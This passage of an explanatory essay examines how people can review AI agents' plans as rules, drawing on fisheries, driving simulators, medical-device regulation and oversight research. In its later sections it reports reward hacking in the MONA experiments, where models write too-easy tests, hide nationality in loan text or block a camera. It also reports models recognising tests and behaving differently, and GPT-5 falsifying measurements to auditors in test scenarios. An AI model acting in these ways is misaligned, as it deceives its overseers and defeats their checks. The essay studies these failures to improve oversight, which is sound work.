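These scores might favour the rule-based driver because the reacting cars use the same formula, although that driver leads the forecaster by a similar margin in recorded traffic. The simulator also gives every planner perfect information about its surroundings, which real cars lack, and Dauner and colleagues describe the reacting traffic as unrealistically passive.

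### Better ways to judge a trajectory

Closed-loop tests are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for open-loop scores that predict their results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners with both kinds of score. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the planners in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed and near 0 when there is no relationship.

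The reported correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop score is −0.36 across seven planners, but the figures in the paper's table give about −0.14. If distance from the human path were a useful measure of error, the correlation would be close to −1, because planners with smaller errors should drive better. Neither value differs significantly from zero, but with only seven planners, even a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected.

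The second score measures whether a car following the planned path would hit anything or leave the road in the next four seconds, how close it would come to a collision, how comfortable the ride would be and how far it would get. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Across eight planners, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with results in closed-loop driving. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

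The comparison between the two correlations is less reliable than it looks, because they come from different sets of planners and two versions of the closed-loop test. Only three planners appear in both sets. The safety-aware score ranks those three correctly, while distance from the human path ranks them in reverse order. This is encouraging but could easily happen by chance.

The safety-aware score also misranked some planners. SafeDrive, a planner built to avoid collisions, came third on planned paths but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and loses marks for slowness. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of the test that produced these scores reports slow driving separately. Chance may explain part of the drop in rank, since a planner's score can vary by about five points from run to run and SafeDrive was seven points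 behind fourth place.

A survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, similarly concludes that distance from recorded paths is limited evidence of safe driving. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which open-loop error did predict closed-loop failures among planners of the same design. An open-loop score may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of one planner but much less useful for choosing between different kinds.

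Reviewers can therefore improve their trajectory checks as well as replace them with closed-loop tests. Checking what would happen if the car followed a planned path appears to be far more informative than checking whether the path resembles the expected one. It also takes much less computation than a closed-loop test, so reviewers could use it to reject bad planners early and run the full simulation only on the rest. But it can't show how a planner recovers after something has gone wrong, because each path starts from a recorded situation.

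### Futures nobody simulated

A closed-loop test shows how a policy performs in only those futures its modellers thought of. Suppose the stock in the invented fishery grows by 5% a year and the survey is accurate today. As the stock shrinks, the survey estimate stays at 100,000 tonnes because the last fish gather where the survey boat looks. Both rules then keep the catch at 10,000 tonnes a year, and the stock runs out in the fifteenth year. The steep rule looked much safer in the four original models, and no number of further runs with those models would have changed that.

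Annual checks against the tested range would not help either, because the second model, with 15% growth and a survey that reads 50% too high, also predicts a steady reading of 100,000 tonnes. Only a different kind of data could distinguish the two models. This is a good reason for the tuna commission to use tagging and close-kin counts alongside catch rates, although they make monitoring more expensive.

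People can also make a policy look safe by testing it only on models that don't challenge it. CCSBT had some protection against this because members with opposing views had to agree on the range of models before they knew what catch limits the rule would produce. People who expect to lose from a policy often have the most reason to look for ways it could fail.

The hospital could test its AI agent in the same way, by having it move a copy of the appointment database while someone introduces faults, such as a lost connection at step 6 or a batch of duplicate records. Someone other than the agent's developer should choose the faults. Twenty rehearsals without a serious failure would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about 14% of the time, and only for the kinds of fault tested. Even that assumes the agent behaves the same way during the real move as in rehearsal.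 This assumption is safer for a catch formula than for some AI systems.

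## Reviewing an AI agent's plan as a policy

Someone has to write down an AI agent's policy before anyone can rehearse it. CCSBT could write its catch rule as a formula because the rule had to produce only one number every three years. An agent that works for days makes thousands of choices inside a neural network, and nobody can write out the full policy behind them. A reviewer can still approve a short set of rules and let the agent choose its own steps within them.

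### A schedule and a rule for the same job

Suppose a company asks an agent to move a million customer records to a new database over ten days. The agent could submit a trajectory, with 40% of the records moved by day 3 and all of them by day 10. The table shows what a reviewer could ask for instead.

| What the policy covers | In this example |
|---|---|
| The aim | Every customer's record is in the new database and matches the old one |
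| What someone will measure | The share of records that differ from the originals |
| The response to each reading | Below 0.1%, move the next 5%; at 0.5% or above, halt and call the manager |
| Acts that are barred or need a signature | Nobody deletes the old copy without a human signature |
| Who may replan | The agent may reorder the batches; only the manager may change the thresholds or the test for errors |
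| When to stop for good | After three halts, or on day 15, the company stays with the old database |
| When review recurs | After each quarter of the records |

Suppose a fault garbles 2% of the records. By day 3 the agent has moved 400,000 of them, as predicted, and 8,000 are wrong. A reviewer who compares progress with the schedule will find nothing wrong. Under the policy, the agent stops after the first batch of 50,000, when 1,000 records are wrong. If instead the copying is accurate but slow, and the agent has moved only 30% of the records by day 3, the schedule gives it a reason to skip checks to catch up, while the policy lets it continue.

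The rule in the table still has faults, but a reviewer can find them by testing it against possible readings. For instance, it specifies no response to an error rate of 0.3%. The reviewer might ask the agent to repair a batch with that error rate, check it again and move only 1% next time.

It also matters which records the error rate covers. Suppose ten batches are perfect and a fault then garbles 5% of the eleventh. If the agent measures errors across everything moved so far, it finds 2,500 wrong records out of 550,000, or 0.45%, and does not halt. The rate for the latest batch alone is ten times the limit. Even if every batch passes, nearly 1,000 customers could end up with a wrong record. Whether that is acceptable depends on which details are wrong, such as middle initials or bank details.

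A program can compare every record with its original, but a person has to catch some mistakes, such as a delivery note that now appears on invoices. Suppose staff read 1,000 records from each batch and halt the move if they find five errors, a rate of 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.5%, they have a 56% chance of halting at each batch. Halting at three errors raises that chance to about 88%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the lower threshold gives each batch an 8% chance of a needless halt, and a move of 20 batches will probably have at least one.

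Keeping the old copy makes the move reversible only briefly, because the copy goes out of date once staff start using the new database. If 2,000 customers a day place an order or change an address, restoring the old copy a week later would lose about 14,000 changes. The company could record each change in both databases until the final review, and require a signature before anyone stops doing so.

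The forecast is still useful because staff need to know roughly when the new database will be ready. It also shows how much time the reviews add. Copying takes seven and a half days at eight batches every three days. If each of the four reviews adds a day, the final approval comes after eleven and a half days. The company can then accept the delay, review faster or review less often.

The agent should not be the only thing enforcing these limits. A separate program can count the errors and release the next batch, and the company can deny the agent's account permission to delete the old database. Both measures apply the idea of a safety filter. The company can test the agent and these controls together in closed loop on a copy of the data.

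Each review can also change how much freedom the agent has. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review AI systems that act on the world. They found stronger evidence for agents' expanding abilities than for anyone's ability to verify their work or recover from their mistakes. As a guideline, which they have not tested, they propose widening an agent's scope only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery, among other things. In the example, the manager might allow batches of 10% after a clean first quarter, but only if someone has also practised restoring the old records, because clean copying doesn't show that restoration works.

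### How people supervise agents now

Many people already supervise coding agents in a way that resembles a policy. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users give full automatic approval more often and also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

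Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company also gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and newcomers may approve each action because that is the default. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

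The figures measure how people behave, but not whether their oversight improved, because Anthropic did not count the harmful mistakes each group caught or missed. Some interruptions have little to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A better test would plant the same mistakes in the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group caught.

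Anthropic argues against requiring human approval for every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells these agents, so it benefits if regulators agree. But its data suggest that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would add much less friction. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or one in every 125. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

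Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the agent presents its intended actions before it starts. The user can edit and approve them all at once instead of answering dozens of separate requests. But if the plan lists only actions, the user has approved a trajectory, and the agent still decides what to do after a failed step. The permission settings in Anthropic's desktop app are closer to a policy. A user can choose to always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, so the agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

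### Check-ins and evidence

People who delegate long tasks to AI often write rules for when it should stop. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own company to describe a months-long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. All 16 were experienced users of AI agents. Their instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice as long as those for the colleague. Participants trusted a colleague to work out what they really wanted but expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead", as one put it, so they added conditions for pausing. One participant required a daily report that included any change in the AI's thinking. Another told the AI to wait for approval of its search terms before starting a literature review.

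These conditions belong in a policy, but much of the rest of what participants wrote resembled a trajectory, with detailed steps and a fixed list of outputs. They wrote that way because they doubted the AI's judgement, and the models they had in mind date from 2025. They would have preferred to steer an AI through quick, frequent corrections, without the social effort of managing a colleague. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should check in when it reaches a milestone or meets an ambiguity, and should first do a small test run of the whole task. They have not yet built or tested these ideas, and the participants never ran their instructions, so the study shows what people want from check-ins but not which ones work.

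A pause helps only if the reviewer can find the decision that matters. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could find such decisions in software projects. In one experiment, they changed five documented behaviours in each program while ensuring that the existing tests still passed. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might instead accept answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its score measures.

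An agent moving customer records could similarly lower its error rate by starting to ignore differences in accents and capital letters, without making any record more accurate. This is why only the manager in the example may change the test for errors.

In another test, eight models acting as monitors read 100 real coding sessions up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. They had to identify the decision and cite evidence for it. With the ordinary log, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When Sun and colleagues grouped each request in the log with the actions and replies that followed, all eight models improved, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. Some of the individual gains were small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all eight models improving.

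Across three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary log fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. Reorganising the log recovered 11 of those 25 percentage points. A company that reviews an agent's work once a quarter therefore gives its reviewers, human or AI, a harder job than one that reviews each batch.

Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that a review takes place when a plan leaves an important choice open, when the agent changes its approach, and when it draws a conclusion. They tried it on five research tasks that contained known problems. In one, checks of an online service passed only because the agent had reused an old response. Codex disclosed all five key problems to the user with the reviews and none without them. Because the tasks were chosen for their problems, the results can't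 show how often such reviews would raise false alarms. They do suggest that events should trigger some reviews, since a change of approach halfway through a quarter may not be able to wait for the next scheduled review.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Requiring approval before irreversible actions works only if the approver can recognise a bad one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how well AI models do this in a simulated online shop. Other AI models, mostly small ones, did the shop's back-office work, such as refunding late deliveries or handling product recalls. The right action often depended on a fact that was easy to miss, such as a change to delivery dates during a strike, announced in a memo with a dull title.

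The supervising model followed a recorded run. Before every refund, cancellation, e-mail, stock adjustment and final sign-off, it received the work so far and the next action. It could let the action through or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run. Its input did not include whether the run ended in failure. Of the 87 runs, 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded.

To score a replacement action, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the agent's original action, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. Because agents sometimes recover without help, they also ran the original action five times from the same state. The replacement's score was the difference in success rates.

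| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

The supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run but improved the success rate by less than half. Noticing trouble seems to have been easier than choosing the single action that would fix it. That favours a rule to halt and call a person, since the supervisor then only needs to notice the trouble. Canale and Soulis did not test such a rule. Some supervisors may also have stepped in for the wrong reason or after the first harmful action.

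False alarms would matter more in a workplace where most runs succeed. Suppose 95% of runs are good, and the supervisor stops every bad run and 12% of the good ones, the rate implied by three false alarms in 25. In 1,000 runs it would call someone 164 times, and 114 of those calls, about 70%, would be unnecessary. The people answering could soon develop approval fatigue too.

Models that explain failures well are not always good at preventing them. In a second test, Canale and Soulis gave models the complete record of each failed run, told them it had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. In live supervision, it often stepped in early to make the agent read a document or look up an order, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took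 both tests showed no clear difference between them. Anyone choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on live supervision.

These results may not carry over to stronger agents. One small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a better agent, which completed 92% of a set of tasks on the first attempt, they found none consistent enough to use.

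Irreversible actions can also be common, as in the shop. Runs averaged 17 points at which the supervisor could step in, and the failing runs averaged 66 steps, so roughly a quarter of the steps needed a check. That is far more than the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample, about half of which was software work. Requiring a human signature for each irreversible action might suit the database move, where the only ones are deleting the old copy and no longer updating it. An agent that sends refunds all day would need a limit on the amount, or an AI supervisor that calls a person only when it is uncertain.

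### Approving a medical device's future updates

Regulators of medical AI already approve some rules for change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device on the evidence for a particular version, so a company that wants to improve its software may have to apply again. The company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the plan describe the future changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA officials explained in a webinar that a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no further application. This applies to every type of device, with or without AI.

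In one of the agency's examples, retold by the device design company StarFish Medical, software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when someone may be deteriorating. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software on new patient data to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects real emergencies almost as well as before. The plan fixes in advance how much detection may fall, how the manufacturer will retrain the software and which tests the new version must pass. The agency doesn't need to know what the retrained model will look like. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the manufacturer must submit a new application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

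Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not score well by memorizing patients. They also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

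If each version may detect 1 percentage point fewer cases than the one before, ten updates could lower detection from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Fibresolve's overall targets prevent this because they stay fixed. Small losses for one group of patients could still add up, though, if the plan only compares each version with the previous one and sets no minimum for that group.

These plans leave more time for human review than a policy for an AI agent does. As *AEGIS* explains, devices on the market are generally locked, so they do not keep learning by themselves, and any change needs controlled testing even within an approved plan. The company's staff can therefore examine each update before patients encounter it. An agent moving records responds to new readings within minutes, so more of its checks have to run automatically. *AEGIS* also notes that the FDA's database of harmful events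 cannot capture a gradual decline in a device's accuracy, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. An approved plan for fixing the software is therefore of little use unless someone notices the decline another way.

Few companies had used the option by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year, or 16.7%. The agency did not finalise its guidance until that December, so this figure is a poor guide to how popular the plans will become. The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts changes that a company specifies at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not set out how detailed the specification must be. A plan that allowed any improvement would leave the regulator with nothing definite to check, much like the smelt triggers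 that only required people to meet.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

A written policy limits what an agent may do but doesn't change what its training rewarded. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to favour actions that lead to the highest total reward over the whole task. The agent may therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get, even if its developers would object to the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* (2025).

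Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive by training each action only on the reward for that action:

training reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. In a version that looks several steps ahead, the agent adds up the rewards over those steps, plus the approval at the end. This closely resembles receding-horizon control, with approval replacing the terminal cost. The long-range judgement therefore comes from the overseer, whom other people can question.

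Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task, and for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had never seen. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

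The company moving its customer records could create the same incentive by letting an agent write the test for errors and then rewarding the agent for a low error rate. Someone else should first approve the test on its own merits.

In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but said identical finances left "very little disposable income" when the applicant was English. A second model checked the text for mentions of nationality and found almost none. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the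 first model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using nationality to decide. With MONA, the same change made almost no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without knowing nationality.

The evidence does not support the idea that the check taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

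The third setting was a small simulated grid with two blocks, where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the block going in. The agent could obstruct the camera with one block, then push both in and collect two rewards. An agent trained to look one step ahead, with good approval, pushed in a single block as intended. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera.

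In the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all when the overseer's approval contained random errors. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to learn the trick. Outside a simulation, developers would have to find that range of horizons without knowing in advance what the trick was.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each rewritten application. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its rewriting, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The need to keep approval separate from results makes MONA awkward to combine with adaptive management, in which people learn by comparing predictions with results. An overseer who revises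 the approval standards after every project may restore some of the same incentive.

MONA also does not address cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. The two language-model experiments do not measure this drawback, because the developers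 did not want the strategies that MONA prevented in them. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made a possible exception for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

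## What reviewers lose by approving policies

An overseer who approves a policy may allow bad actions, because she agrees in advance to actions she has never seen. If she approves an agent's steps one at a time instead, she may turn down good ones.

### Too many histories to read

Suppose a reviewer can review a trajectory, which is a single history of check results, in one minute. A policy with ten checks, each with three possible results (good, doubtful or bad), allows 3^10 = 59,049 different histories. Reviewing them all would take her almost 25 working weeks, and an eleventh check would triple that.

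The comparison makes trajectories look better than they are. If each of the ten readings independently has a 90% chance of matching the forecast, all ten will match only 35% of the time. Otherwise, one of the 59,048 other possible sequences of readings will occur, whether or not the reviewer has examined it.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sandcastle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. A fixed plan of digging twice and then building succeeds in 43.75% of cases. A branching plan of digging until the moat exists, up to three times, and then building succeeds in 46.875%, with an average of 1.75 digs instead of 2. The fixed plan already has six possible histories, since the moat may appear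 on the first dig, on the second or never, and the castle may then stand or fall. The branching plan has eight because the moat may also appear on the third dig.

Littman and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to tell whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a given level. The calculation is easy when the system's description lists every possible state, even for plans that branch or loop. But a system described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have over a billion states. When the description lists facts instead of states, evaluating a fixed sequence or a branching plan is PP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking whether most true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. Nobody knows a fast general method for that. Evaluating a plan that loops is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

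Letting a plan branch doesn't put its evaluation in a harder complexity class. Fixed sequences are also hard to evaluate, because chance affects their results. Without randomness, a reviewer could check a fixed sequence by simulating it once, but evaluating a looping plan would still be PSPACE-complete.

A stopping date makes a looping policy easier to check. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that evaluating a compact policy over a limited number of steps is PP-complete, even if the policy uses the whole history. But some problems have no compact optimal policy, so a reviewer who insists on a compact policy may have to accept worse results.

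These findings concern exact answers in the hardest cases. A reviewer who accepts an approximate answer can simulate 1,000 random histories and estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points, however many histories are possible. This works badly for rare disasters, because a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 histories has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000.

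For those, she can use limits that hold in every history. If an agent's bank card has a total limit of £1,000, she knows without reading the 59,049 histories that the agent can't spend more than that in any of them. The tube around a controller's plan works the same way, because its width allows for every possible sequence of disturbances up to the assumed maximum.

She can also ask for a rule that uses less of the history. Suppose the agent's response depends only on the number of the check, the current reading and how many earlier readings were bad, and the agent stops for good at the third bad reading. Then she has at most 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 cases to review.

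Limits and short rules don't make up for everything reviewers lose by approving policies. The card limit prevents overspending, but the agent could still buy the wrong things, and nobody can set a limit on an unforeseen kind of harm.

### Policies nobody can read

Anyone with the data can work out what the tuna commission's one-page catch rule will do, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret. The model can describe its own policy in plain English, but the description may be wrong. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that explanations that don't reflect how an agent works can make people trust it too much.

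Reviewers could in principle rely on mathematical proof instead of reading the policy. A verification tool for a neural network that controls a machine takes a range of starting states and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the machine could reach. If that set contains no forbidden states, the controller is safe from every starting state in the range. But the calculated set is always somewhat too large, and the excess can grow at each step until the tool can no longer prove that a safe controller is safe.

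Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tried four such tools on 12 control problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Controlled system | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind another that brakes suddenly | 5 seconds | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3 seconds |
| Four-rotor drone reaching and holding a height | 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes; one failed |
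| Aircraft avoiding another | 10 seconds | Proved for two starting rates of descent; violations found for two faster ones |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 seconds | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 40 seconds | No tool proved it |

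The tools are useful within this range. They found real faults in the aircraft controller and proved other networks safe. But none of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. An agent that reads web pages and writes software for several days is far outside that range. It also has no equations of motion, and nobody has a formula for most of what its users want.

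Checking a network by itself, without the system it controls, is easier. An example is verifying that an image classifier gives the same answer after every small change to an image. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem. Their scoring rules allow for mistakes by the tools, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. They also note that many tools assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on which software runs the network.

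Designers can make proofs easier. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller for the robot in the table, but 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to tolerate uncertainty. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) go further and train a controller together with its proof of stability, partly because exact checks of finished controllers are hard to extend to deeper networks and larger systems.

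*Vancomycert* (2026) describes another approach, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions, the control envelope, keeps the system safe forever. They then derive a condition, and any network that meets it has the same guarantee. This avoids following the loop step by step, but the tools must still be able to check the network.

For a large model, reviewers can approve only the limits around it, which are enforced by ordinary software that people can read and verify. Reviewers have to rely on evidence from tests to judge what the model does within those limits.

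### Tests that the agent may recognise

A catch formula gives the same answer in a simulation as at sea, but a language model can often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within months.

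A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider the question unprompted. The scores may also partly reflect differences in the material, such as the test records being mostly short questions and answers while the real ones included more coding sessions. Li and colleagues found that records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, and they corrected for this.

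There is less evidence about whether recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on one coding task that invited cheating. When a line added to the prompt said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without the line. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and real tests seldom include such a line.

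A model may also reason about its own training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reviewed ordinary behavioural tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models, although the tests never mentioned training. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for this reasoning throughout training, since a test of the finished model could come too late.

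Recognising a safety test doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI notes that the model may misjudge what the test rewards and, for instance, obey a dangerous instruction it should have refused. Some of its models' reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 2% of real jobs. If it behaves the same way in rehearsals, 200 rehearsals have a 98% chance of revealing at least one violation. If it recognises 80% of the rehearsals and breaks no rules in those, the chance falls to 55%, and a clean record would be only weak evidence that the agent follows its rules in real jobs. Trajectory review is less affected by this problem, as long as an ordinary program carries out exactly the steps that the reviewer read.

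Reviewers can make rehearsals more realistic by building them from records of past jobs. They can also collect evidence from real work, starting with small, reversible jobs. An agent may also be able to tell small jobs from large ones, so someone should watch it closely again each time its scope grows.

### Limits that creep

Small permitted changes can add up over repeated reviews, as with medical device updates that each lose a little accuracy. Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to £100 without asking, and every three months its managers may raise that limit by up to 5% of its current value. After 20 reviews, or five years, the limit could reach £265 (£100 × 1.05^20) without anyone having decided that an agent should pay out that much unsupervised.

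Reviewers can also miss a slow change in results if they compare each quarter only with the one before. If the share of mistaken refunds normally varies by 10% from quarter to quarter, an underlying rise of 5% each quarter won't stand out. Measured against the first quarter, the rise passes 10% by the second review and 60% by the tenth.

A fixed reference value prevents this here too. The managers could allow small changes until the limit is 20% above the original £100, and then require a full review of whether the agent should handle larger refunds. Three increases of 5% would bring the limit to £116, and the fourth would trigger the review.

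But fixed references go out of date. With inflation of 2% a year, £100 at the start is equivalent to about £110 five years later, so a limit held at £100 would slowly tighten. The managers can deal with predictable changes like this by tying the reference to a price index from the beginning. For other changes, they can apply the old and new references side by side for a few reviews, so that people can see how much of an apparent improvement comes from the new reference. People needed this comparison when Canadian scientists lowered the critical limit for northern cod.

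Exceptions may also loosen the limits. If managers approve one refund above the £100 limit each week because each case seems deserving, the limit remains in writing but no longer holds in practice. A cumulative cap, such as ten exceptions a quarter, would make them reconsider the limit itself.

### Influence on readings and reviewers

Feedback depends on readings that reflect the state of the world, but a planner's actions may change a reading without changing what it is supposed to measure.

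A planner can make its measured results look better than its true results without any deception. Suppose a water company's planner controls the pressure in 100 districts, only ten of which have gauges, and pressure is adequate 90% of the time in every district. If the planner learns to keep pressure adequate all the time in the ten districts with gauges, the measured figure rises from 90% to 100%, while the true average rises only to 91%. Moving the gauges at random each month would remove most of this effect, if the planner couldn't predict where they would go.

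A planner can also make its own forecasts come true. A bus company's planner might predict few passengers on a route and cut the service. The remaining passengers then buy cars, and the next count matches the prediction. A reviewer who compares forecasts with results would trust this planner more each year. She could learn more by restoring the service on a few routes chosen at random and counting again.

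Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors in test scenarios to avoid regulatory violations, though it deceived less often than the earlier model o3.

Having someone else take the measurements, with instruments the planner can't control, helps only partly, because separate measurements can miss the same problems. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, points out that developers increasingly judge such agents step by step, in both training and testing. If training and testing use the same definition of progress, an agent that has learned to satisfy one may satisfy the other without making real progress. Independent measurement therefore works best when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as asking customers whether they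 received their refunds instead of running a second program over the same records.

Influence on reviewers is harder to measure. A planner that prepares the options can make the one it ranks highest look good by presenting it beside two poor ones. If its developers reward it for approvals, it may learn which descriptions people accept. Reviewers may also begin to approve policies simply because they have approved similar ones before.

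One way to check whether reviewers' standards have shifted is to mix some old proposals, unlabelled, in with the new ones. If reviewers rejected 20 proposals last year and now approve 12 of them, their standards have shifted, and they can ask why. They may have learned that the risks were smaller than they thought, or they may have become used to the risks. Someone outside the project could judge the same 20 proposals to help separate the two explanations, although that person brings assumptions too.

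### Attention after approval

Approving a policy changes the reviewer's job. Instead of making frequent decisions, she waits for rare exceptions, and people do this badly.

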